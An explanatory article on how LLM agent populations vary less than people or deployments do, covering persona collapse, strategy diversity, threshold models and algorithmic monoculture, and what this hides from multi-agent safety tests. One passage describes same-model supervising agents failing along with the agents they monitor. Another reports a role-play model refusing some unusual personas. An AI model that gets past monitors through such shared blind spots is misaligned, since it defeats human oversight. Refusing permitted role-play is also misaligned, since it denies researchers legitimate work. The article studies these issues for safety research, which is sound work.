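# Behavioral homogeneity in populations of LLM agents and what it hides from safety tests

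## What is a homogeneous population of LLM agents, and how can it hide a danger?

A homogeneous population of LLM agents is a group of AI programs, each running on a large language model (LLM), whose answers or actions vary less than those of the population they represent. Researchers build groups of LLM agents to simulate people or to study how many AI systems behave in a shared environment. In both cases, a lack of variety can distort the result. The group may seem cooperative or stable only because no agent in it was different enough to disrupt it. It may also seem more fragile than the real population because all its members make the same mistake.

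### Basic terms

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment of a text, and writes by drawing one at a time according to those probabilities. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text. Further training, called post-training, then turns this text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions.

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly words are chosen. At a temperature of 1, the program draws words with the probabilities the model assigns. If the model assigns 80% and 20% to two candidate words, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 94% and 6%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 67% and 33%. A higher temperature makes word choices vary more around what the model already favors, but it does not give two copies of the model different goals.

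An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads a situation, remembers earlier ones, and acts or speaks, and the surrounding software feeds back the consequences. A persona is a description (age, job, politics, temperament) of a person the researcher tells the model to act as. In a simulated society, many agents talk, trade, vote or share a resource under rules that the researcher sets. If every agent runs on the same model, the society is a single-model population, even when each agent has its own persona. A mixed-model population runs on two or more models.

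A population of LLM agents can be homogeneous even if every agent has a different biography, because agents with different personas may still behave alike. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, therefore judge variety by what the agents do.

### Two standards of comparison

Whether homogeneity is an error depends on what the simulation stands for.

When a population of LLM agents stands in for a human public, its spread of behavior should be compared with the spread among real people. Wu and colleagues separate this spread from the average because a simulation can get one right and the other wrong. They give the example of a game won by whoever guesses closest to two-thirds of the average guess. OpenAI's GPT-4 reproduced the popular human guesses of 33, 50 and 66, but it chose the numbers in between far less often than people did. A researcher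 who compared only the averages would have found little wrong. Wu and colleagues also reviewed 21 papers on simulated societies, 14 of which compared their results with human data. All 14 checked the average, but nine also checked the spread, and most of those nine found less spread among the agents than among people.

Some questions about people can be studied without much variety among the simulated agents. In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, residents end up in separate neighborhoods even though they all have the same fairly mild preferences about their neighbors, so a simulation of that process can use uniform agents. According to Wu and colleagues, variety matters most for questions about tipping points, the shape of a distribution, or the path a society takes.

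The other standard is a set of deployed AI agents. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) treats populations of interacting agents as a subject of safety research in their own right and lists homogeneity among the conditions a tester should vary. If a harmful pattern changes when the agents become less alike, their similarity is probably part of the cause. When a company runs ten thousand copies of one model, a test with copies of that model represents the deployment accurately, and adding humanlike variety would make the test worse. The test becomes inaccurate when the real deployment mixes models, instructions or owners and the test does not.

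The same simulation can therefore be wrong about a town and right about a fleet of software agents.

### Where the likeness comes from

Agents may resemble each other because they share a model, because their different models resemble each other, or because they have influenced each other.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured how similar answers are within and across language models. They asked 301 people and 16 models to name a city, a color, a month and nine other things. They queried each model 50 times per question in each version of the task, with no memory between queries. The agreement rate is the chance that two independent answers match. If a share p of a group's answers name Paris, a share q name Tokyo, and so on, the agreement rate within that group is close to p² + q² + ...

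In the version that gave no reason to match or to differ, people agreed 14% of the time, about the rate expected if seven answers were equally popular. Copies of one model agreed 58% of the time, more than if only two answers were equally popular. Pairs from different models agreed 36% of the time, so adding a second model reduces the initial similarity but leaves much of it. The data are from November 2025 and the models are no longer the newest, so the exact rates may have changed.

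Ballestero and colleagues also ran one version of the task that rewarded matching another player and one that rewarded differing. When matching was rewarded, copies of one model matched 72% of the time, compared with 31% for people. When differing was rewarded, copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

None of these agents talked to each other. In a simulated society they do, and each agent's output becomes part of what the others read. Pierucci and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which LLM agents gave way to their peers or settled on shared conventions. They also describe a small simulated social network in which they varied the order of news items and the visible likes on them. They wanted to find out which of the two makes agents converge on the same items, an effect that an isolated agent cannot show.

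Agents that end in agreement may have persuaded each other, or they may have been heading for the same answer anyway. A solo reference, which runs the same agents without contact, separates the two cases. The distinction matters to anyone trying to restore variety, because new discussion rules don't change the 58%, and changing models does not by itself stop agents from following each other.

### A missing behavioral type

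A behavioral type is a stable strategy that part of a population shares. The types that matter most for safety tests appear in social dilemmas, where each member gains by taking more but everyone loses if all members do so.

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, measured types among 44 students in Zurich. The students played in groups of four, and each received 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. The project paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token in it, so contributing a token cost its owner a net 0.6 and earned the group 1.6. Each student would end with 32 tokens if all four contributed everything, and with 20 if nobody contributed. If one student kept everything while the others contributed everything, that student would end with 44 and the others with 24.

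Each student also filled in a table stating how much they would give for every possible average contribution of the others, from 0 to 20. Thirteen of the 44, about 30%, were free riders, who wrote zero in every row. Half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Another six gave more as others' contributions rose, but only up to a point, and then gave less. In *Conditional cooperation*, Thöni and Volk (2018) pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 observations and again found that conditional cooperation was predominant and free riding was frequent.

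If 30% of people are free riders, a random group of four has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of containing at least one, and a group of ten has a 97% chance. The result is not very sensitive to the exact share, since with 20% free riders a group of four would still have a 59% chance of containing at least one.

If a population has no free riders, none will appear in any group, however many groups the researcher runs. A rare type, by contrast, will probably appear if the researcher runs enough groups. For example, a type that makes up 1% of a population appears in only 4% of groups of four, but a hundred such groups have a 98% chance of including at least one agent of that type. Experiments suggest that populations of LLM agents can lack free riders.

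A free rider lowers a group's contributions by more than the tokens they withhold, because the others react. Suppose three conditional cooperators start by giving all 20 tokens and then always match the average of the other members. If everyone in the group does this, they keep giving 20. If the fourth member is a free rider, each of the three sees an average of 13.3 after the first round, then 8.9, then 5.9. Real conditional cooperators are less exact. Only four of the Zurich students matched the others perfectly, and most gave somewhat less than the others did, so Fischbacher and colleagues expected contributions to fall in repeated games, at a speed that depends on who is in the group. They were extrapolating from a game that lasted one round. If they are right, a simulation without free riders may still show cooperation declining, but too slowly.

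### A missing spread

A population can have the right average and still lack the extreme members who start a chain reaction. The standard demonstration is in Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does. Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, one with threshold 0, one with threshold 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows until all 100 have joined.

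The average threshold in this crowd is 49.5. If all 100 people had that threshold, nobody would act, because nobody would go first. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives a starker case, a group in which everyone has threshold 1. This group is far more eager to act than Granovetter's crowd, but nobody in it acts, because nobody has threshold 0.

The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd that is rioting at time t, and F(x) the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Then

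r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the riot stops growing where F(r) = r. Granovetter applied the rule to crowds whose thresholds follow a bell curve around 25. With little spread, almost nobody riots. As the standard deviation grows, the final number of rioters creeps up to about six. At a standard deviation of roughly 12.2 it jumps to nearly 100. A simulation with a spread of 12 would thus predict a handful of rioters in a town where the true spread is 13 and almost everyone joins. Past the jump the number falls again, toward 50, so more variety does not always mean more danger.

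Small chance differences in who is in the crowd matter as much. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1 in the original crowd, the riot ends with one rioter. Granovetter also drew random crowds of 100 from a city in which every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common. About 37% of such crowds contain no instigator, and another 14% stop at one rioter. Even a properly varied population therefore needs many runs before a quiet outcome is much evidence of safety. Granovetter warned that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes", and this applies directly to a safety test in which nothing went wrong.

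The model assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko relaxed this assumption by having each person act with probability 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L))), where T is the threshold and L the share already active, both in percent, and a smaller m means more noise. At m = 0.2, one of the levels they used, each member of the group with threshold 1 has a 45% chance of acting at the start, so the group no longer waits forever. Members who share a threshold of 49.5 each have a chance of about 0.005%, so noise does very little to start a group whose thresholds are far above the share already active.

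Sampling at a nonzero temperature gives LLM agents some noise of this kind, so a uniform population won't necessarily stay frozen. The amount of noise depends on the model. In the version of the naming task that rewarded different answers, Ballestero and colleagues found that copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11% of the time, while copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B agreed 93% of the time. In 50 tries, Gemma produced an average of fewer than two different answers per question. A society of Gemma agents would therefore probably have few early movers.

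### Missing encounters between different agents

Some failures occur only when two kinds of agent interact. Suppose agents on one model write dates with the day before the month, and agents on another write the month first. Each kind exchanges dates with its own copies without error, so each passes a test run on its model alone. But the two kinds misread each other's dates. If a share p of a large population runs on one model and the rest on the other, a random pair is mixed with probability 2p(1 − p). That probability is 50% for an even split, 18% when one model has a tenth of the population, and zero in a single-model test.

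The naming experiment contains a mild form of this. When Ballestero and colleagues paired different models, agreement fell in every version of the task, including the one that rewarded matching. The 72% agreement between copies of the same model therefore overestimates how well a mixed population would agree when it has to settle on a common choice.

Differences in how agents treat each other matter more than differences in taste. Wu and colleagues describe experiments with a repeated game where two players can cooperate or cheat. Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 kept cooperating with partners who cheated up to 30% of the time, while the later Llama 3 was more exploitative. A population of only Llama 2 agents would look harmonious and would contain no agents that exploit the others, but in mixed groups such differences can lead to unequal payoffs.

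### Dangers that uniformity exaggerates

Testing copies of one model can just as easily overstate a danger. Suppose five agents check the same piece of work, and each misses 10% of the faults. If they are copies that miss the same faults, 10% of the faults get past all five, but if their mistakes are independent, only 1 in 100,000 does. Different models do not err independently, so the rate for a real mixed team lies somewhere between these figures. A test with five copies gives the 10% figure, which can be thousands of times higher than the mixed team's actual rate.

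If a team really does consist of copies, 10% is the right answer. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) addresses this case. Developers often set supervising agents to watch working agents. When both are built on the same kind of model, the supervisors can inherit the biases of the agents they watch and fail along with them. A simulation with more variety than the real team would understate this danger.

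Copies of one model can also exaggerate crowding. Wu and colleagues describe a simulated evacuation in which personas made groups behave differently, but individual agents still took surprisingly similar paths. People in the naming experiment avoided each other far better than copies of a model did, with 4% agreement compared with 27%. An evacuation or market full of copies may therefore show a jam that a human crowd would avoid.

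The direction of the error depends on the habit that the copies share. If a hundred agents all wait for someone else to act, the danger looks smaller in the test than it is, and if they all run for the same door, it looks larger.

### The older idea of algorithmic monoculture

Concern about many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm is older than LLM agents. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, call this "algorithmic monoculture". The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a region that grows only one crop. The analogy suggests that a shared algorithm is dangerous in a shock, but Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that it can also do harm under ordinary conditions.

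In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or buy a ranking from a common vendor, whose algorithm is more accurate. All rankings contain errors. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list. If both bought the algorithm's ranking, the second firm gets the second name on the list, and the list's errors have already affected the first firm's choice. If the second firm had used its own evaluator, it would have hired the top name on a separate list, unless the first firm had already hired that person.

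Two conditions decide whether sharing hurts. Call the top two candidates on one list π₁ and π₂, and the top candidate on an independent, equally accurate list σ₁. The formal condition for preferring a fresh list is

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0.

One condition is that when two such lists disagree about the best candidate, the top name on either list is still better on average than the name below it. The other is that the firm that hires second does better when the firm that hires first uses a less accurate ranking, because more good candidates are left. When both conditions hold, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the human evaluators and that each firm should buy whatever its rival does. But when both firms buy it, both end up with worse hires than if they had kept their evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess' paradox, in which a new road slows everyone's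 journey.

The losses they computed are small. In an example with three candidates, the total quality of the hires fell by about 4%. In one with three firms and four candidates, each firm's result fell from 0.552 to 0.551. The harm also depends on the kind of error in the rankings. Under the Plackett–Luce model, a standard way to describe noisy rankings, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. A very accurate algorithm brings the firms close to the best possible hires whether or not they share it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there, but leaves the question open for other models.

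Averages can hide what happens to individual candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that when employers share an algorithm, all of them may reject a candidate it rates poorly. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) extends this concern to different systems that share components, which can also fail the same people.

Ballestero and colleagues apply the idea to language models. They call similarity that exists without any incentive "primary monoculture", and similarity that agents adjust in response to rewards "strategic monoculture". They again use a hiring market as an illustration. Half of the applicants are highly productive, and two firms use AI agents that read either CVs or cover letters, which are equally informative. Highly productive applicants make up 73% of each firm's hires if the two agents read different kinds of document, but 69% if both read the same kind. A test that artificially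 varied what the agents read would miss this loss of four percentage points, because the deployed agents in this market are alike.

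## Do agents given different personas give different answers?

Agents given different personas usually give different answers, but the differences follow a few labels in the persona and leave out much of the variety found among people. On political surveys, agents disagree more across party labels than real partisans do, and less within them. On other tasks, agents with very different personas can give the same answer. Persona collapse is the loss of differences between agents with different personas.

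Researchers first ran into the problem when they used models to simulate survey respondents. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) traces that idea to *Out of One, Many* (Argyle et al., 2023), in which OpenAI's GPT-3 was given the demographic profiles of Americans and reproduced the direction of several political differences between groups. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) then found that GPT-3.5 mostly reflected the views of liberal, college-educated Americans. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee et al., 2024) found that simulated samples could match human averages but varied less than human answers do. The models in these studies are long out of date, so the results cannot establish how today's models behave.

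### An experiment with 1,144 personas

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured persona collapse in eight models. They built personas from 26 attributes, including age, country, occupation, politics, medical history, hobbies and the five main personality traits. They generated 2,000 random combinations and removed 856 that were incomplete or contradictory, such as a five-year-old accountant. Each model played the remaining 1,144 personas.

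Every agent did three tasks. It took a personality test with 44 statements, each rated from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). It judged 131 moral scenarios, also on a five-point scale, and introduced itself three times in free text. Xiao and colleagues had personality test answers from 2,058 people in the United States. They had no human answers for the other two tasks, so they could only compare the models with each other.

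Four of the models are general-purpose: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The other four had extra training for role-play.

### Four measures of variety

The first three measures treat a respondent's 44 answers as a point in 44-dimensional space, so respondents who give similar answers are close together.

*Coverage* measures how much of the human range the agents reach. Xiao and colleagues draw a sphere around each real respondent, extending to that person's k-th nearest human neighbor. Coverage is the share of these spheres that contain at least one agent. The spheres are larger where people are sparse, so the measure allows for unusual respondents. Even a perfect simulation would fall short of 1, because chance leaves some spheres empty. With k = 5, a fresh sample of 1,144 people from the same population would cover about 89% of the spheres.

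The *Hopkins statistic* detects clustering. It compares the distance from randomly chosen agents to their nearest fellow agent with the distance from random points in the same region to the nearest agent. If A is the sum of the first set of distances and P the sum of the second, then

H = P / (P + A).

When agents are scattered at random, the two sums are about equal and H is near 0.5. When agents sit in tight clusters, most random points fall in the gaps between the clusters, so P is much larger than A and H approaches 1. When agents are evenly spaced on a grid, H moves toward 0.

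*Local intrinsic dimension* is the number of independent directions in which neighboring respondents differ. On a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbors. On a flat surface it multiplies the number by 4, and in d dimensions by 2 to the power d. Xiao and colleagues estimate d from the distances r₁, r₂, ..., r_k to a point's k nearest neighbors:

d = −1 / [average of log(r_i / r_k) over the first k − 1 neighbors].

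In a space of many dimensions, most neighbors are almost as far away as the k-th, so the ratios of their distances are close to 1, the logarithms of those ratios are close to 0, and the estimated dimension d is large. This measure detects when agents vary along too few dimensions, which coverage can miss. In one constructed example, agents placed along a single line passed through 89% of the human spheres.

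The last measure is simpler and applies to one question at a time. If a share p₁ of respondents choose the first option, p₂ the second, and so on, the *effective number of options* is

E = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + ...).

If 80% choose one answer and 10% choose each of two others, the sum is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66, so E is about 1.5. Three answers are in use, but the variety is only about halfway between everyone agreeing (E = 1) and an even split between two answers (E = 2). The sum in the denominator is the agreement rate from the naming experiment, which is the chance that two randomly chosen answers match.

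### Results on the personality test

None of the eight models came close to the human sample on every measure.

| Population | Coverage | Local dimension | Effective options (out of 5) | Hopkins statistic | Gap between "high" and "low" agents (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 14.4 | 3.69 | 0.57 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 5.3 | 3.36 | 0.69 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 7.3 | 2.98 | 0.71 | 4.2 |
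| Qwen3-30B | 0.44 | 5.8 | 3.02 | 0.68 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 5.1 | 3.23 | 0.70 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B (role-play) | 0.16 | 4.6 | 1.36 | 0.91 | 4.1 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B (role-play) | 0.56 | 4.6 | 2.35 | 0.72 | 9.6 |
| HER-32B (role-play) | 0.38 | 6.8 | 3.58 | 0.65 | 11.0 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her (role-play) | 0.06 | 22.3 | 4.49 | 0.50 | 1.1 |

Seven models had a local dimension between 4.6 and 7.3, about a third to a half of the human 14.4, and were more clustered than people. CoSER-Llama-8B was the most extreme. It gave the neutral answer, 3, 83.7% of the time and never chose 2 or 4. Its Hopkins statistic of 0.91 means random points were about ten times as far from the nearest agent as the agents were from each other.

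MiniMax-M2-Her failed in the opposite way. Its answers were more varied than people's on two of the measures, so a researcher who looked only at variety would have picked it as the best model. But its answers were mostly combinations that people do not give, and its agents reached only 6% of the human spheres.

In the personality data, the agents in most models formed several dense groups near the middle of the human range and left its edges empty. This differs slightly from Wu and colleagues' description of the typical LLM agent as an "average persona". Xiao and colleagues found that adding more personas did little to fill the gaps and extra training on personas narrowed the population further.

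The design of the personas probably accounts for some of the clustering. Each persona rates five personality traits as low, neutral or high, which allows only 243 combinations. People's traits vary by degrees, so agents that follow their personas closely will look more clustered than people do, even if nothing else is wrong.

### Faithful agents can be caricatures

Because the personas specify the traits, Xiao and colleagues could check how well each agent followed its instructions. They computed the rank correlation between the assigned level of a trait and the agent's test score. If the three levels are equally common and scores vary within each level, this correlation cannot go much above 0.94, even when scores from different levels never overlap. Qwen3-32B reached 0.94, and four other models had correlations above 0.9.

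The five most faithful models would score well on a test that examined one agent at a time. But they also had the largest gaps between agents assigned a high level of a trait and agents assigned a low one. Measured by Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups, these gaps ranged from 7.7 to 13.7.

Xiao and colleagues compare these figures with personality differences between human groups, where d is usually between 0.1 and 0.5 and researchers call a value of 2 "huge". That comparison is too strict, because nobody picked those human groups for being high or low on the trait. A fairer one would compare people who score in the top third on a trait with people who score in the bottom third. If the scores follow a bell curve, d is about 4.1. By this standard, Qwen3-4B and CoSER-Llama-8B have gaps of a normal size, but the five faithful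 models still exaggerate the gap by a factor of two to three.

Most of the exaggeration has to come from a lack of variety within each group. Two averages on a scale from 1 to 5 can differ by at most 4 points, so d can reach 13.7 only if the spread within each group is less than 0.3 of a point. Qwen3-32B's "high extraversion" agents therefore have nearly the same score on that trait, whatever their age, job or country.

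### Collapse changes with the task

A model can pass a variety check on one task and fail it on another. Qwen3-4B had the best coverage on the personality test but used an average of only 1.20 of the 5 options on the moral scenarios. On 17 of the 131 scenarios, all 1,144 of its agents gave the same rating. CoSER-Llama-8B, which gave the most uniform answers on the personality test, had the highest local dimension of any model on the moral scenarios (45.3) and used the most options (an average of 4.27).

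The personas' political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's moral ratings. Without human answers to compare with, it is hard to say whether that is too low, because many scenarios involve private disputes that may not divide people along party lines.

High variety on the moral scenarios may also be partly noise, since an agent that answers at random scores well on both local dimension and effective options. Each agent wrote three self-introductions, which allows a check for noise in that task. For MiniMax-M2-Her, the persona explained only 17% of the variation in style, so three texts by one agent differed almost as much as texts by different agents. Qwen3-4B was the most consistent, with persona explaining 51% of the variation, but 13.6% of its introductions opened with the same formula.

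Xiao and colleagues searched the introductions for keywords to see which persona attributes appear in free text. On average, 89% mentioned the persona's gender and 86% its country, but only 57% mentioned its politics, 30% its age and 23% its social class. They conclude that a society of such agents would look mixed in gender and nationality but lose most of its differences in age and class.

The figure for age is doubtful because the keyword search can miss a stated age. For the oldest personas, the keywords include "retired" and "sixties", but "I'm 62 years old" does not match. Llama 3.1 8B's measured rate for age is only 20%, even though it begins its introductions with a fixed sequence of name, age, gender and location. The result for social class is more reliable, although the search misses agents that convey class through their job or neighborhood.

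Some personas were lost because the model refused to play them. HER-32B sometimes refused to play a person with an intellectual disability, and it rejected a neurotic, disagreeable accountant without formal education as contradictory. Xiao and colleagues had deliberately kept such profiles because some real people are unusual.

### Whether newer and larger models close the gap

Most of the eight models are open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and none is a general-purpose proprietary frontier model. The human reference covers only the United States, while the personas come from several countries. Xiao and colleagues expect that a worldwide reference would be harder to cover and make the gap larger. But the mismatch could also overstate the gap, since an accurate simulation of a Nigerian might fall outside the American range and count as a failure.

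Other studies from 2026 avoid this mismatch by copying each persona from a real survey respondent. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) tests two open models this way on three American surveys, and OpenAI's frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on one of them. GPT-6.1 Sol did worst, with answers that had only 41% of the human spread within each party, compared with 56% for Google's Gemma 4 and 91% for Qwen3.8 on the same survey. The gap between Democrats and Republicans in its answers was 2.23 times as wide as among people, and party explained 7.56 times as much of the variance as it did among people.

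Suppose, for example, that two parties of equal size each have a standard deviation of 1 on some question, and their averages are 0.67 apart. Party then explains about 10% of the variance. If the standard deviation within each party shrinks to 0.41 and the gap between averages widens to 1.5, party explains about 77%. Yet the overall standard deviation falls by only a fifth, from 1.05 to 0.85. A researcher who checked only that figure would see a mild loss of variety and miss that members of the same party had become nearly interchangeable.

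Bang and colleagues ran GPT-6.1 Sol at low reasoning effort and had it answer all 14 questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent. They read the open models' answers separately for each question.

A larger European study avoids that problem. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 agents from respondents in 28 countries, giving each agent one respondent's recorded attributes, and asked each question in a separate call. Among people, the persona predicted 19% of the variance in answers to 15 questions, and the other 81% came from everything the persona left out. On the same scale, that remainder was only 26% for agents on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15% for agents on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Asking GPT-5-mini the same question again did not make up the difference, because the variation between runs was only 12% of the human remainder.

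Suchecki and Florès also counted the independent directions in which answers varied, and found almost ten among people and about five in each of the two models. This count is a different statistic from Xiao and colleagues' local dimension, so the two results can be compared only in direction, not size. The agents were closer to the average answer for their profile than the real people with that profile were. But the correlation between an agent's answers and those of the particular person it copied was only 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other.

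Simulated people can fail to match real respondents even when each question has roughly the right mix of answers. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) compares whole sets of 100 answers. It measures the distance from each real respondent to the nearest agent, finds the distance that 95% of respondents fall within, and divides that by the same figure for distances between real respondents. A second sample of people scores about 1.00. Unlike coverage, this ratio keeps rising as the agents get further from the respondents.

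Six models scored between 1.20 and 1.37 on two American surveys. A crude baseline, which draws each answer independently from the human results for that question, beat all six, scoring 1.16 and 1.25. The baseline had an advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted it to the same people. In a smaller test, the stronger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro roughly matched the baseline on one survey, but neither did as well as a simple statistical model that also copies the correlations between pairs of questions.

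Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found a similar pattern in Lithuanian data. Their *Plausible but Not Valid* compared 37 models with 263 employees on 68 questions about work. A simulated employee's answers varied less across the questions than a real employee's, with a standard deviation of 0.79 instead of 1.19. Their *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) extended the comparison to 47 text-generating models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The newest model scored clearly below an earlier one in five of ten product lines and clearly higher in none. The score combines several kinds of resemblance to the human data, and it is so noisy that a second group of 100 real employees scored below the best models. The results are therefore better evidence that new releases bring no steady progress than that any one model falls short of people.

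Richer personas have not removed the problem either. A digital twin is an agent built from detailed data about one real person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those of the people they were based on, and were only slightly more accurate than the underlying model's answers without the personal data. In *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025), twins' answers about trust in the health system also varied less than people's and were less often extreme.

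The gap persists in the 2026 tests of newer models. Bang and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol an American survey, and the gap was wider for it than for the two open models. There is still little evidence on the strongest systems.

### Better knowledge of the public

Larger models do get better at the related task of estimating how a population will answer. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human choices and opinions. A score of 100 means the predicted shares match the human ones, and 0 means the model does no better than giving every option an equal share. For example, if people split 70 to 30, an even guess is off by 20 points. A prediction of 62 to 38 is off by 8 and scores about 60.

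The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, but longer reasoning did not meaningfully improve them. Hu and colleagues tested five top models on specific groups, and all five did worse than they had on whole populations, with the largest drop for groups defined by how religious they are. Post-training improved predictions on questions where people mostly agree and worsened them on questions where people are most divided. A safety test may need to include people who believe conspiracy theories or score high on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others, but the top models did very badly on both, often worse than guessing that people split evenly across the answers.

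Models have improved since SimBench was published in 2025. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) expresses a model's accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would give an equally good estimate. This number is V / G, where V is the average variance of one person's answer and G is the model's mean squared error. On 961 older survey questions, small open models matched 6 to 8 people, GPT-6 Astra matched 21, and Claude Fable 5.2 matched 23. On new polls from October and November 2026, the best model matched 49.

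This is progress from a low base. On a question that divides people 60 to 40, a sample of 23 has a typical error of about 10 percentage points. The progress is also weak evidence about how much agents vary, because in most of these tests the model stated percentages for a whole population rather than playing individual members. A model can correctly estimate that 40% of a group disagrees with the majority and still give the majority's answer whenever it plays a member of that group. When Bang and colleagues had the model answer as a panel of 16 personas, the result was not consistently better.

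### The case that the problem can be solved

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that lack of diversity is one of five tractable challenges for simulations of people. They attribute it to how developers train models, and note that most studies have tried only a few of the available remedies. Because developers optimize models to be helpful assistants, training them for realistic simulation could bring gains fairly easily. Researchers could also put long interviews into the prompt, adjust a model's internal activations, or ask for a group's distribution of answers instead of one person's answer.

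Anthis and colleagues had already described the pattern that the 2026 surveys found, in which a simulation can show large differences between groups while portraying each group as a uniform stereotype. They warn that explicit demographic labels, the most common way to write a persona, may encourage this.

They cite a test by Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average effects across 70 experiments, compared with 84% for laypeople. This result does not show whether agents' answers vary, because a model can predict an average effect without reproducing any differences between individuals. In a more relevant study, Park and colleagues built agents from interviews with 1,052 Americans. The agents predicted the participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants' own answers from two weeks earlier did.

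That figure is hard to compare with the correlation of 0.20 for digital twins because the two measure different things. An agent that always gives the most common answer will often be right, which raises its accuracy, but the correlation depends on getting the differences between people right. According to *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, the data behind the interview study are not public, which makes it harder to find out how much of the 85% came from typical answers.

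Most of the 2026 tests used ordinary persona prompts instead of the remedies that Anthis and colleagues propose, so they do not refute that proposal. They do give reason to doubt that general progress in AI will solve the problem by itself, at least for agents that act as individuals. For now, Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, where a false alarm does little harm. In a safety test, the more serious error is missing a kind of behavior that real people or deployed agents would show.

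## Do LLM agents choose as wide a range of strategies as people do?

LLM agents usually choose from a narrower range of strategies than people do, even when their average behavior looks human. Some populations of agents are almost uniformly cautious or generous, while others are almost uniformly aggressive or selfish.

Unlike survey answers, choices in a game have payoffs. In games, too, an average can hide the absence of a type of player. If half the players always cooperate and half never do, the average rate of cooperation is 50%. It is also 50% if every player cooperates half the time, but only the first population contains free riders.

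### A race between two AI developers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had about 340 people play a game that represents two companies developing AI. In each round, both players choose at the same time between a Safe move, which advances them 1 step, and an Unsafe move, which advances them 1.5. An Unsafe move also earns more points immediately, 2.4 against a Safe opponent and 2.0 against an Unsafe one. A Safe move earns 1.0 and 0.6 respectively. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and tied players get 50 each.

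The winner, or each tied player, then risks losing everything, including the prize. If a player made n Unsafe moves in T rounds, the probability of this setback is

q = p_max × n / T,

where p_max is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. A player who finishes behind faces no such risk.

The best strategy depends heavily on the opponent. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds. If both players always choose Safe, each ends with 9 + 50 = 59 points. If one chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize and ends with 110.4 points, while the other ends with 8.6. Even when p_max is 90%, a single Unsafe move carries only a 10% risk, so the winner can still expect about 99 points. But if both players choose Unsafe in every round, each can expect only 6.8.

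Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their predictions that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that a person's willingness to take risks would predict Unsafe play. In exploratory analyses, people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so and, less certainly, when they had fallen behind in the race.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, compared these people with seven models. Each model played without a persona against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

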